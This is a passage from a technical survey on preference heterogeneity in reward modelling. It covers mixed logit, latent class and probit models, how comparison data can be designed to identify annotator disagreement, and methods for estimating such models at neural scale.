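They also fitted the mixture to human answers to the driverless-car dilemmas and found three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, protected doctors and executives. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. A developer who used that model as an annotator would probably miss the minority view.

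But the components don't always represent values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third by population in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its main component. This looks like an inconsistent memory of one fact. In tests on synthetic data, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, and two of the fits to language models used nearly five. Chawla and colleagues note that they can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise without modelling the correlations.

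### Factors and personal weights

Factor models give each person a position along a few dimensions of taste instead of assigning them to a class. If the dimensions are length and humour, a person can have any combination of tastes for the two, whereas a latent class model would need a separate class for each combination.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for such dimensions in ordinary preference data without annotator labels. For each of 550,000 pairs, they calculate the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses:

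$$z=\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-).$$

Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction serves as a separate reward. For a new user, the method tests every reward on a small set of that user's choices and gives more weight to the rewards that predict them well.

Some of the directions match recognisable qualities. With embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, the best of the first 100 directions identified the preferred response in 96.4% of the tests of humour and 79.8% of the tests of user-friendliness. A single reward trained on the same data scored 69.0% and 50.6%. Picking the best of 100 directions on the test data exaggerates these gains. With about 80 examples per quality, the best of 100 random directions would score about 65%. The improvement on humour is much too large to be due to chance. Over the whole benchmark,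 though, the best single direction scored 73.5%, only slightly more than the single reward's 71.4%.

Unlike the factors of a mixed logit, these directions depend on which responses were paired, not on which ones annotators preferred, apart from a correction for the average of $z$. This is because the method calculates them from $zz^\top$, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes $z$ to $-z$ but leaves $zz^\top$ the same. If paired responses differed greatly in length, length could become a leading direction even if every annotator had the same taste for it. Almost all the information about a user's tastes comes from the small set of choices they provide later.

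Other personalised reward models use data about people earlier in the process. Imai and colleagues describe PAL (2025) as based on ideal preference points, and Chawla and colleagues cite MiCRo (2025), which combines a mixture model with context-based routing. To learn where annotators' tastes vary most, a developer could estimate the covariance matrix of their weights, $\Omega$, and find its principal directions. Estimating these directions reliably usually takes several choices from each identified annotator.

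## Collecting comparisons that identify differences between annotators

A developer who wants to fit a mixed logit or latent class model has to plan for it when collecting comparisons. Many preference datasets don't record who made each choice, or have only a few choices per person, and no estimation method can recover differences in taste that the data don't determine. Small changes to data collection can help, such as asking some annotators the same question twice or showing them three responses instead of two.

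### One comparison per annotator

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B by 3 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer B by 10. The first group chooses A 95% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 57% of comparisons. But B has the higher average utility, by $0.4\times10-0.6\times3=2.2$. A would also win 57% of comparisons if every annotator preferred it by 0.29. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the two populations produce the same data, so no method can determine from the data which response has the higher average utility.

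*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem arises for any continuous link function when there are at least two types of annotator. This extends earlier results by Siththaranjan and colleagues and by Procaccia and colleagues. The paper also shows that standard estimators, including maximum likelihood, can't consistently estimate from anonymous data how much the reward gap varies between annotators.

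Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, trace the problem to the logistic curve, which flattens out, so an annotator who prefers B by 10 has almost the same effect on the win rate as one who prefers it by 5. If each unit of reward instead added 5 percentage points to a response's win rate, A would win 65% of comparisons in the first group and none in the second, or 39% overall. That is 11 points below 50%, which correctly implies that B is ahead by 2.2 on average.

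### Asking the same annotator twice

Asking annotators the same question more than once shows whether they disagree with one another or answer inconsistently. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out what these repeats add. If a choice of A scores +1 and a choice of B scores −1, $m$ is the average score an annotator would get over many repeats. The mean of $m$ across annotators is $\mu$, and its variance, $\tau$, measures persistent disagreement.

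Two different annotators disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$. One annotator who answers twice gives two different answers with probability $(1-\mathbb{E}[m^2])/2$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{disagreement between annotators} - \text{disagreement within an annotator} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

If two annotators disagree on a pair 40% of the time, and an annotator who judges the same pair twice contradicts their first answer 15% of the time, $\tau$ is $2\times(0.40-0.15)=0.5$. If annotators never contradicted themselves, $\tau$ would be 0.8. With 400 annotators who each judge the pair twice, the standard error of $\tau$ would be about 0.04. Collecting that many judgments for every pair in a dataset is too expensive, but Saravanan and colleagues intend repeats for a smaller calibration sample.

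Asking the same annotator to repeat a comparison distinguishes the two populations in the earlier example. In both populations, two different annotators disagree 49% of the time. Where everyone prefers A by 0.29, an annotator's two answers also differ 49% of the time, but in the divided population they differ only 5% of the time.

A high $\tau$ doesn't prove that people have different values. Annotators who interpret the instructions differently will also disagree persistently.

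Some annotators may have no preference. If the interface forces them to choose and they pick at random, their answers look the same as those of someone with a weak, inconsistent preference, even when they answer twice. An abstain option measures the share of such annotators directly. A 50–50 split on a pair could mean that everyone chooses inconsistently, that half always prefer A and half always prefer B, or that nobody has a preference. Asking annotators to compare the same pair twice identifies the second case, and an abstain option identifies the third.

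In simulations with 512 anonymous answers per pair, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably distinguish noise, persistent disagreement and missing preferences only when they added both repeated comparisons and an abstain option, with at most 64 observations of each. Abstentions are still ambiguous, because an annotator might abstain when the options seem tied, when the comparison seems meaningless, or to save effort.

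### Estimating average utility from repeats

Two answers per person also give a rough estimate of the average reward gap. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the probability that one annotator chooses particular responses in both of two comparisons. Applying the model to the same pair twice gives the variance of the win probability across annotators, which they use to correct for the curvature of the logistic function around the average gap. In the example with the divided population, this method would estimate from exact data that B is ahead by 1.25. The true gap is 2.2, but the method gets the sign right, while ordinary reward learning gets it wrong.

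The approximation can fail because a pair of answers gives little information about how strong a preference is. If the 40% who prefer B did so by 4 units instead of 10, A's average utility would be 0.2 higher than B's. But A's win rate would rise only from 57.2% to 57.9%, and annotators would contradict themselves 6.8% of the time instead of 5.4%.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeated comparisons a developer needs from each annotator to rank AI models by average utility when the closest two differ by $\Delta$. They put every annotator's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, with a known factor $\beta$ that converts them into units of noise. For a fixed $\beta$, the number of answers needed from each annotator grows in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, and no method can make it grow more slowly.

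A simple method does much worse. It estimates each annotator's gap by maximum likelihood, limits the estimate to the possible range, and averages over annotators. If an annotator's true gap is at the top of the range, the estimate can be too low but never too high. Adding annotators doesn't remove this bias. The bias shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of repeats, so the method can need a number of repeats proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. For $\Delta=0.01$, that is 10,000 times a constant, whereas $\log(1/\Delta)$ is 4.6.

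The better methods start from an exact formula for an annotator's reward gap. If $p$ is the annotator's probability of choosing A, the gap is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

With $d$ answers, a developer can estimate the first $d$ terms without bias, because $p^k$ is the probability that the annotator chooses A in $k$ answers out of $k$. If the annotator chooses A $W$ times, the estimate is $H_W-H_{d-W}$, where $H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$. With three answers, choosing A every time scores 1.83 and choosing it twice scores 0.5. Choosing B as often gives the same scores with a minus sign. The developer averages the scores over annotators. The missing terms shrink exponentially as $d$ grows, so the number of repeats depends on a logarithm.

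Aiyer and Shao give two alternatives:

- A calibrated version keeps the maximum likelihood estimates but replaces each possible value with a number chosen to make the average nearly unbiased.
- A "Russian roulette" version draws a random number of repeats for each annotator and gives more weight to the later terms to make up for the annotators who stopped early. It needs only a constant number of repeats on average, although a few annotators must answer many times. In one set of simulations, this average was between 1 and 2.24.

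In simulations based partly on Chatbot Arena votes, these three methods performed well when tastes varied more or the mix of tasks changed, while the simple method sometimes needed many more repeats.

The constant factor on the logarithm depends strongly on how extreme people's preferences are. Each extra answer multiplies the bound on the error from the missing terms by roughly $\sigma(\beta)$, which is 0.73 if the largest possible gap, $\beta$, is 1 unit of noise, 0.95 if it is 3, and 0.99995 if it is 10. In the divided population, three answers per annotator would give an average score of +0.25, which still favours A. The average wouldn't turn negative until each annotator had answered about 50 times.

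Milder preferences need fewer repeats. If 60% of annotators preferred A by 1 and 40% preferred B by 1.6, A would win 50.6% of comparisons even though B would be ahead by 0.04 on average. Six answers from each annotator would be enough to give the average score the right sign, but the score would be only −0.004, so the developer would need about half a million annotators to distinguish it from zero. More repeats would move the average towards −0.04 and reduce the number of annotators needed.

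Existing data are far from this. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user.

### Whether repeated answers are independent

Saravanan et al. and Aiyer & Shao assume that an annotator's repeated answers are independent draws with the same probabilities, but neither paper tests this with human annotators. People may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Suppose everyone has the same tastes and chooses A 70% of the time. Two annotators would then disagree 42% of the time. If annotators copied half of their repeated answers from memory, they would contradict themselves only 21% of the time, and the formula would give $\tau=0.42$ even though there was no persistent disagreement.

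Tiredness has the opposite effect. In the earlier example with 40% and 15% disagreement, suppose tired annotators answered one fifth of the repeats at random. They would contradict themselves 22% of the time, and the estimate of $\tau$ would fall from 0.5 to 0.36.

The assumption also depends on what the noise represents. If it represents things about the annotator that the analyst doesn't know, as McFadden thought, a person may give the same answer every time. Gölz and colleagues allow for this by letting one user's answers to a repeated question be perfectly correlated. In that case, repeats show that the disagreement is persistent but don't measure how strong anyone's preference is.

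A developer can reduce the effect of memory by putting other tasks between repeats or saving the repeats for a later session, and by swapping the left and right responses. Varying the delay helps check whether memory still has an effect. If annotators agree with themselves much more often after ten minutes than after a week, memory is probably affecting the answers, though their tastes may also have changed. The developer can also ask about the same quality using a different pair, such as a long and a short answer to a new prompt. Annotators can't copy their earlier answer, but the analyst must assume that their taste for length is the same for both prompts.

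### Choosing from three responses

Three-way choices can reveal differences in taste even if each annotator makes only one choice. An earlier section showed how such choices identify correlations in a probit model. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply the idea to mixed logit with rewards that are linear in features. They first show that pairwise choices can fail to reveal these differences. If half the annotators have weights $\theta$ and the other half have weights $-\theta$, every pair splits 50–50, whatever $\theta$ is.

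Adding a third option breaks this symmetry. In the earlier example with two long answers and a short one, every pair split 50–50, but the short answer won 42.5% of three-way choices instead of the 33.3% it would win if nobody cared about length. A 2-unit advantage over the long answers raises the short answer's share by more than a 2-unit disadvantage lowers it, so the differences between annotators no longer cancel out.

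Chidambaram and colleagues take their general result from Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*. One best-of-three choice from each of infinitely many annotators identifies the whole distribution of weights under these conditions:

- The distribution doesn't have very heavy tails. Normal distributions meet the technical requirement, but lognormal ones don't, so the theorem doesn't cover them.
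- The responses' features vary continuously in every direction around a point where they are all zero.
- Annotators' tastes are independent of the features of the responses they see.

Annotators don't have to rank the two responses they reject. The third condition holds if the developer assigns prompts and responses at random. It may fail on a public website where people write their own prompts, because someone who likes short answers may ask different questions from someone who likes long answers.

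EM-DPO uses the expectation–maximisation algorithm to train a separate policy for each latent type of user. To test it, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three types of user choosing between short personality descriptions. The first two types each made up 30% of users and had exactly opposite tastes. Each user made one choice, from either two or three descriptions. The table shows how accurately the best of the trained policies predicted each type's choices.

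| Method | Type 1 | Type 2, opposite to type 1 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, best of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO policies, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved accuracy for the two opposed types but slightly reduced it for the third. The method was still far less accurate than training with known types, partly because the known-type policies were trained on a large amount of data. A three-way choice contains more information than a pair, so better identification may not explain the whole improvement.

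In another experiment, based on polls from four countries, each simulated user answered 32 two-option opinion questions. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, with differences of at most three percentage points.

### What features add to pairs

A developer can use features to make pairs more informative. Suppose that in the earlier population, where 60% prefer A by 3 and 40% prefer B by 10, A differs from B only in being more detailed. Then the first group has a weight of 3 on detail and the second has a weight of −10. The developer writes versions of A that are closer and closer to B.

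| Difference in detail | Win rate of the more detailed response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2% |
| 0.5 | 49.3% |
| 0.25 | 43.8% |
| 0.1 | 45.2% |
| 0.01 | 49.5% |

The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, with a slope of 1/4, so for small differences the win rate is about 50% plus a quarter of the average reward gap. In the last row, the more detailed response's win rate is 0.55 points below 50%, so the anonymous pairs identify the average weight as −2.2.

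This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because those apply when each annotator can assign any reward to any response, so their opinion of a much more detailed answer can't be inferred from their opinion of a slightly more detailed one. The linear model connects the two opinions. Fox and colleagues emphasise that their proof needs only this kind of local variation in features, not extreme values.

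Annotators with weights $\theta$ and $-\theta$ cancel out in every comparison, so even perfectly varied pairs from a mixed logit can show only how many more people have $\theta$ than $-\theta$. Ichimura and Thompson (1998), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of a binary choice model with random coefficients*, show that binary choices identify the distribution of the coefficients, up to each person's scale, if the coefficients all lie in one half of a sphere, which rules out such opposites. For instance, this holds if everyone prefers accurate answers, even if they disagree about length, humour and everything else. Assuming a normal distribution with a non-zero mean can also make the distribution identifiable, but the result then depends on the distribution being normal.

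Text embeddings are unlikely to meet these requirements without help. The theory needs responses whose embeddings differ slightly in every direction, but an embedding may have 1,000 numbers, and rewriting a sentence changes many of them at once. Features also tend to be correlated. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) gives an example with two buyers and two cars, one of which has both a higher price and better mileage. Two models predict the same choices, even though a higher price makes a car more attractive to richer buyers in one model and less attractive to them in the other. Similarly, if the longer response were always the more accurate one, comparisons could not show whether annotators preferred length or accuracy.

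Measuring small differences also takes many comparisons. Distinguishing the win rate from 50% by two standard errors would take about 440 comparisons at a difference of 0.1 and about 33,000 at 0.01. The calculation also assumes that noise stays the same as responses become more alike. If annotators compare near-copies more accurately, as they might when the only difference is a corrected typo, the estimated average will be wrong. A practical approach is to choose a few features, such as length and hedging, and have a language model rewrite responses to vary each feature separately over a moderate range.

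### Limits on finding types

Three-way choices don't always identify latent classes when the responses come from a fixed list without features. Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, describe two populations, each with two equally common types, who rank four options:

| Population | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
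| 2 | B, A, C, D | A, B, D, C |

The distribution of rankings over any three options is the same in both populations. For example, half the people in each rank A, B and C in the order A, B, C, and half rank them B, A, C. The populations differ only in how preferences between A and B relate to preferences between C and D. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D in the first population, but prefers D to C in the second. Two comparisons from the same person, A with B and C with D, are therefore enough to tell the populations apart.

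This example shows that panel data is useful even when every question has only two options. Oh and Shah give an algorithm that uses the correlations between a person's answers to two and three different pairs. It recovers the types if their win rates are different enough and the comparisons link all the options. In favourable cases, the number of people required grows as $r^{3.5}n^3$ for $r$ types and $n$ options, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The $n^3$ factor makes the algorithm impractical for long lists of individual responses, so a developer would again need to describe the responses by features or group them.

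Features don't guarantee identification either. Zhao and colleagues study mixtures of Plackett–Luce models, which generate a ranking through repeated logit choices from the remaining options. With features, a mixture of two or more types always has some parameter values that the data can't determine. For two types, though, they give a condition under which such values would almost never arise by chance.

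The analyst doesn't need types if each person makes enough varied choices. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that if the feature differences in a person's comparisons cover every direction, the win probabilities determine all of that person's weights. With ten features, this takes at least ten suitable pairs. One answer per pair isn't enough to estimate a win probability, so the analyst would need many more than ten answers or would have to combine information across people.

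### Planning the study

Economists face similar decisions when they design stated-choice surveys, which ask people to choose between hypothetical options. Giving each person more tasks produces better panel data, but respondents get tired and answer less carefully. A developer should randomise the order of the tasks so that tiredness doesn't affect some pairs more than others. The analyst can then estimate separate scales for early and late tasks. If the scale is lower for late tasks, annotators are choosing less consistently and the sessions are probably too long.

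*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) cites evidence that comparisons are less biased, more consistent over time and less mentally demanding than scores for individual responses. Adding a third response to a comparison of two increases the reading by half. A choice between two responses conveys at most 1 bit of information, or 0.5 bits per response read. Picking the best of three conveys at most 1.58 bits, or 0.53 per response, so it is useful mainly for identifying things that pairs can't. Ranking all three conveys at most 2.58 bits, or 0.86 per response, which is a better use of the reading time, provided annotators think about second place as carefully as first. Annotators would probably skim long lists of long responses, and larger sets can also introduce context effects.

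A developer can combine several kinds of question. For example, 1,000 annotators might each complete 20 tasks: 14 new pairs, 4 best-of-three choices and 2 repeats of earlier pairs. This would give 4,000 three-way choices and 2,000 repeats, with an identifier linking each annotator's 20 answers. The repeats should cover a small set of pairs that many annotators judge, because spreading them over 2,000 different pairs would give only one repeat per pair, too few to learn much about any of them. How the policy should handle any disagreement is a separate decision. The table lists what each kind of data can identify with unlimited annotators.

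| Data | What it identifies | Main conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| One pair per annotator, no features | The win rate of each pair | Doesn't identify the order of average utilities or the spread of tastes |
| One pair per annotator, linear rewards | The average weights, and the full distribution if no two annotators have opposite weights | Small, continuous differences in features; noise that doesn't depend on similarity |
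| The same pair twice per annotator | Persistent disagreement | Independent answers; says little about strength of preference |
| The same pair many times per annotator | The order of average utilities, if the gap isn't too small | Independent answers; extreme preferences need many more repeats |
| Pairs with an abstain option | The share of annotators without a strict preference | Doesn't separate ties from refusals or incomparable responses |
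| One best-of-three choice per annotator, linear rewards | The full distribution of weights | Continuous features, random assignment and no very heavy tails |
| Several different pairs per annotator | Which tastes go together, and latent types that differ enough | Stable tastes; comparisons that link all the responses |

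## Estimating these models at the size of a neural reward model

Standard training software can fit logit and nested logit rewards directly, because both models have formulas for the probability of a choice. Probit and mixed logit usually lack such formulas. Economists have developed many ways to estimate them without one, mostly for models with a few dozen parameters. A reward model can have billions, and developers train it on small batches of comparisons, so only some of these methods work for reward models.

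### Formulas and integrals

Every random utility model defines a choice probability as an integral over the noise. With Gumbel noise, the integral has a closed form, the softmax. McFadden's theorem gives a closed form for every generalized extreme value model, so the software only has to differentiate the formula.

Normal noise generally has no such solution. For a choice among $n$ responses, the probit integral has $n-1$ dimensions, one for each utility difference. A pair requires only $\Phi$, and numerical routines can compute the two-dimensional probability for three responses quickly and accurately. Panel data are harder because if an annotator's correlated utilities affect 20 comparisons, the probability of all 20 choices is a 20-dimensional integral.

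The mixed logit integral has one dimension for each taste that varies between annotators, so with five varying tastes it has five dimensions whether an annotator made 2 comparisons or 200. This makes mixed logit the easier model to estimate for most panel data.

### Simulated maximum likelihood

Write $L_n(\theta)$ for the probability that annotator $n$ would make all their recorded choices if their weights were $\theta$. Mixed logit averages this over the mixing distribution. Simulated maximum likelihood replaces the exact average with an average over $K$ random draws. With normally distributed weights, the steps are:

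1. For each annotator, draw $K$ vectors of standard normal numbers, $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and keep them fixed.
2. Turn each vector into a possible set of weights, $\theta_k=\mu+Az_k$, where $\mu$ is the current estimate of the average weights and $AA^\top$ is the current covariance matrix.
3. Calculate $L_n(\theta_k)$ for each draw by multiplying the logit probabilities of the annotator's choices.
4. Average the results to get $\hat p_n$.
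5. Add up $\log\hat p_n$ over annotators, change $\mu$, $A$ and the shared reward to increase the total, and return to step 2.

Keeping the draws fixed stops the objective from jumping between evaluations. Train (2012) points out in *Simulation-Assisted Estimation* that the procedure treats the simulated probabilities as if they were exact.

The average $\hat p$ is unbiased, but its logarithm is not. The logarithm curves downwards, so an underestimate of $p$ lowers it by more than an equal overestimate raises it. If the probability has variance $v$ across draws, then

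$$\mathbb{E}[\log\hat p]\approx\log p-\frac{v}{2Kp^2}.$$

With $p=0.5$, a standard deviation of 0.2 and 16 draws, the bias is $-0.04/(2\times16\times0.25)=-0.005$ per comparison, or −500 over 100,000 comparisons. An ordinary logit has no spread in tastes and therefore no such bias, so simulation would lower the mixed logit's log-likelihood by 500 relative to the ordinary logit's, when a difference of 2 can be statistically significant.

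The bias also distorts the estimates, because training can reduce it by shrinking the spread of tastes. With a single new draw at each step, the best spread is always zero, because the logarithm of $L_n(\theta)$ is concave in the weights and its average over any spread of weights is never higher than its value at the mean. Training would then remove the variation in tastes no matter how strongly annotators disagreed. More draws weaken this effect but don't eliminate it.

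Panel data make the problem worse, because a product of many probabilities varies more across draws than a single probability. Suppose an annotator with average tastes makes 20 comparisons in a balanced design, and every feature differs by one unit in every comparison. If there are five independent tastes, each with a standard deviation of 1, the variance of $L_n$ is more than ten times the square of its mean. By the formula above, reducing the bias to 0.01 per annotator would take at least 500 draws.

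Using new draws for each minibatch doesn't remove the bias, because over many steps the gradients average to the gradient of the biased objective. The lognormal version of MixDPO uses a loss of this kind, the log of a 16-draw average. Imai and colleagues describe its gradients as unbiased, which is true for the 16-draw loss but not for the exact integral it approximates. The bias is small at their starting values. With a log-probability gap of 10, it is about −0.0006 if the policy agrees with the annotator and −0.005 if it disagrees.

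More data alone doesn't help either. *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) cites a 1995 result by Lung-Fei Lee that the number of draws has to grow faster than the square root of the number of observations for the simulated estimator to match exact maximum likelihood in large samples. A developer who collects four times as much data should therefore more than double the number of draws.

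### Making each draw count

Halton draws fill the space more evenly than random draws, which tend to leave gaps and clusters. The sequence for the first taste starts 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, and the inverse of $\Phi$ turns each number into a normal draw. In the MixDPO example with a gap of 10, the exact win probability is 0.744. The first 15 Halton draws give 0.742, while 15 random draws would typically be off by 0.03.

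Halton draws work with a neural reward because they change only which weights the simulation uses. When many tastes vary, however, the draws for different tastes can be strongly correlated. Each taste uses a different prime number, and the first 16 values for the seventh and eighth tastes are $1/17,\dots,16/17$ and $1/19,\dots,16/19$. These rise together, so the two tastes would be almost perfectly correlated in a simulation with 16 draws. Scrambling the sequences prevents this.

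Quadrature is better still when only one or two tastes vary. It evaluates the integrand at chosen points and weights them unequally. MixDPO has one random strength, so 16 quadrature points would take about as much computation as its 16 draws and remove nearly all the bias. Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Nibbering (2026) explain in *Scalable likelihood-based inference for limited dependent variable models* that the number of evaluations grows quickly with the number of tastes. At 30 points per taste, three tastes need 27,000 evaluations and five need 24 million. *Designed Quadrature to Approximate Integrals in Maximum Simulated Likelihood Estimation* (2020) chooses points and weights for several dimensions together, as an alternative to equally weighted quasi-random draws.

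Probit needs a different kind of simulator. Simply drawing utilities and counting how often the chosen response has the highest utility gives a count that changes in jumps and can be zero, which has no logarithm. *Simulation Methods for Probit and Related Models Based on Convenient Error Partitioning* therefore recommends simulators that are always positive and change continuously with the parameters.

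The Geweke–Hajivassiliou–Keane (GHK) simulator has both properties. It handles the utility differences one at a time. In the earlier example where A and B had a correlation of 0.9, C wins if two standardised differences with a correlation of 0.95 are both positive. The first is positive with probability 0.5. GHK draws a positive value $z$ for it and calculates the probability that the second is also positive, $\Phi(3.04z)$. The average of that probability over many draws is 0.898, and multiplying it by 0.5 gives the correct probability that C wins, 44.9%.

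A developer can differentiate GHK with standard software and attach it to a neural reward model, but the bias from taking logs remains. GHK is unnecessary for pairs and triples, where direct numerical routines are more accurate, and it becomes less reliable with larger sets. In the simulations in *SAUSS* (Lee, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a standard GHK program returned no estimates in the attempted runs with 16 options.

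### Using each annotator's choices to guide the draws

Most draws from the whole population are a poor match for any one annotator. Several methods instead work with the annotator's posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible set of weights after taking the annotator's choices into account. They rely on Fisher's identity:

$$\nabla\log P_n=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\big(L_n(\theta)f(\theta)\big)\,\big|\,\text{choices of } n\big].$$

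The exact gradient is the posterior average of the gradient for known weights, so a single exact draw from the posterior gives an unbiased gradient estimate. Once the weights are fixed, $\log L_n$ is a sum over comparisons, so a minibatch can contain only some of an annotator's choices.

**Expectation–maximisation**, the algorithm used for latent classes in an earlier section, applies this idea by alternating between finding the posterior and refitting the model. A developer can replace the full refit with a few gradient steps on the network. Latent classes need no simulation because their likelihood is an exact sum. With continuous tastes, finding the posterior usually needs simulation, and Frazier and colleagues warn that doing this accurately can take many draws at every iteration.

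Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, used expectation–maximisation to find careless users of a chatbot that shows answers from two different models. In their model, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks model A's answer with probability $1/2+\eta(\mu-1/2)$, where $\mu$ is A's win rate among attentive users. A user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu=0.6$, or have $\eta=0.2$ with $\mu=1$. Cai and Li assume $\mu$ is known, and suggest that a developer could estimate it from a few dozen expert-labelled comparisons. Under this assumption, they prove the algorithm converges to the truth as the numbers of users and answers grow, although expectation–maximisation in general can get stuck at a local maximum.

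**Hierarchical Bayes** is common in conjoint analysis, the marketing surveys in which people choose between hypothetical products. The analyst puts a prior on the mean and covariance of people's taste weights, then alternates between drawing each person's weights, given their choices and the current mean and covariance, and drawing a new mean and covariance, given everyone's weights. This gives taste weights for each person and a measure of uncertainty. The method can work when the network is frozen and only a small set of taste weights on top of it varies between people. Sampling the network's own weights is impractical because most samplers need repeated passes over the whole dataset for each draw.

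**Variational inference** replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q_n$, usually normal, and maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\log P_n\ge\mathbb{E}_{q_n}[\log L_n(\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(q_n\,\|\,f).$$

One draw from $q_n$ gives an unbiased estimate of the bound's gradient, so the method suits minibatches and neural rewards. With 3,196 annotators, as in Community Alignment, and five tastes, storing a mean and a standard deviation for each annotator's tastes takes about 32,000 numbers. The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is the KL divergence from $q_n$ to the posterior, and extra draws don't reduce it. The one-draw simulated likelihood is the special case where $q_n$ is the population distribution regardless of what the annotator chose, which is why it fails so badly.

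A poor approximation can make predictions less accurate. *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation* (Schmidt, 2026) simulated 20 shoppers choosing among five products in up to 800 categories, with tastes generated by a factor model. With 800 categories, the typical error in the predicted probabilities was 0.141 for posterior sampling and 0.183 for a variational method that treated all the parameters as independent. A mixed logit with one varying price coefficient had an error of about 0.17, so the variational method did worse than the mixed logit even though it fit the correct model.

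In *Scalable Variational Inference for Multinomial Probit Models under Large Choice Sets*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict the distribution of utilities from the options' features and the person's choice. They use a smooth approximation to the rule that the person chooses the option with the highest utility, which avoids sampling from truncated normal distributions. In their simulations, the method recovered known parameters about as well as posterior sampling. However, it gives only point estimates, so measuring uncertainty requires refitting the model to resampled data.

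### Recent estimators for probit

Two methods from 2026 apply Fisher's identity to probit. Lee and colleagues take a batch of choices, draw utilities from the current model and keep only the draws in which the chosen option has the highest utility. They then update the parameters as if the simulated utilities had been observed. In a reward model, this would move each reward towards its simulated utility, as in ordinary regression. The method doesn't take the logarithm of an average, so even one accepted draw per choice gives an unbiased gradient.

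Finding an accepted draw is slow when the model assigns a low probability to the actual choice. A choice with a predicted probability of 1% takes about 100 attempts. Lee and colleagues therefore switch to a more sophisticated exact sampler after a set number of failures. From a bad starting point, this took 1.9 seconds, compared with 37.9 seconds for a version that gave up on choices without an accepted draw. Giving up also made the coefficient errors 2.5 times as large. A developer shouldn't skip such comparisons, because they contradict the current model.

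Lee and colleagues used five draws per choice in their applications. Frazier and colleagues used only one, but each of their updates used the whole dataset. They fitted an unrestricted probit to 1,070,436 pasta purchases across ten brands, using 100,000 updates. A neural reward model couldn't make that many passes over its training data.

Minibatches reduce the computation needed for each update, but Lee and colleagues still made 652 and 3,137 passes over the data in their two applications. They chose these run lengths to keep the error from the algorithm small relative to sampling error. In a simulation with four options, 51 passes gave errors at most about 15% larger than 813 passes did. Their proofs cover models with a fixed number of parameters, so they don't guarantee the same behaviour when a large network is also being trained.

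A practical compromise is to train the network with the ordinary logit loss, store the embedding of every response, and then fit the varying tastes with hundreds of passes over the stored embeddings, which take little compute. The developer should also update the shared reward in this second stage, because the average rewards can change once the model allows for correlations.

Composite likelihood also avoids simulation, by replacing the probability of all an annotator's choices with the product of the joint probabilities of every pair of choices. An annotator with 20 comparisons has 190 such pairs, and in a probit model each needs only a two-dimensional normal probability. Sampling these pairs at random gives an unbiased gradient of the composite objective, so the method works with minibatches and a neural reward. It discards some information, and it treats overlapping pairs as if they were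 independent, so the ordinary formulas for standard errors don't apply.

### Signs that a fit has failed

Mixed logit estimation can stop at a local maximum. In *logitr*, Helveston (2022) fitted a mixed logit to 2,412 yogurt purchases by 100 households from ten starting points. Only one run reached the best log-likelihood, −1,239.3. The worst stopped at −1,343.2, and the software still reported normal convergence. Runs of a second version, which estimated willingness to pay directly, ended between −1,239.3 and −1,342.0. An ordinary logit's final log-likelihood was the same from all ten starting points.

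The best and worst fits differ by only 0.04 per purchase, which a developer watching the average training loss could mistake for ordinary variation between runs. Restarting only the part that handles varying tastes takes little compute, unlike restarting the whole reward model. The developer should compare the results using the same large set of draws, and continue until at least two starts reach the best value.

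**Flat likelihoods.** Very different parameters sometimes fit almost equally well. When Lee and colleagues fitted a probit to purchases of canned tuna, two estimation methods gave estimates of 1.31 and 1.20 for one variance, while the log-likelihoods differed by only 0.5. To check for flatness, an analyst can fix a parameter at several values and refit the other parameters each time. If the log-likelihood changes by less than about 2, the data don't distinguish those values. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, can hide the problem by selecting one answer from many that fit equally well.

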